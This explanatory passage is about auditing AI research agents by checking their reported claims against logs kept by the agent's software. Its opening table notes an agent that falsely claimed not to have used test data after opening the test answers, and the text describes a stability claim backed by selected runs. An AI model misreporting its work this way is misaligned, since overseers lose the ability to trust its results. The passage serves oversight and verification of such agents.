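| It beat the standard method by 8 points | The standard method had half as much training time | Unfair comparison |
| The agent tuned it without using the test data | The agent opened the test answers while tuning | False |

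Only one of the four claims is fully supported. The claim about stability is the most misleading, but it might have passed a simple check because three runs did have similar results. The reviewer has to count the other five runs to see the problem.

For the most important claims, the reviewer should also rerun the saved code, since a program can print a number it calculated incorrectly. The log needs to come from the software that runs the agent, not from the agent itself, and should include failed and interrupted runs. A language model can help match claims to log entries, and a person can check the matches quickly if the model has to cite the exact entry each time.

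A report can match its log and still describe poor research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing to work on the questions behind two unpublished papers. They did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Among other problems, the agents showed poor judgement about what is worth publishing and failed to abandon approaches that weren't working. Other researchers can use the published logs to check what the agents did, but experts in the subject had to judge whether the results answered the questions.
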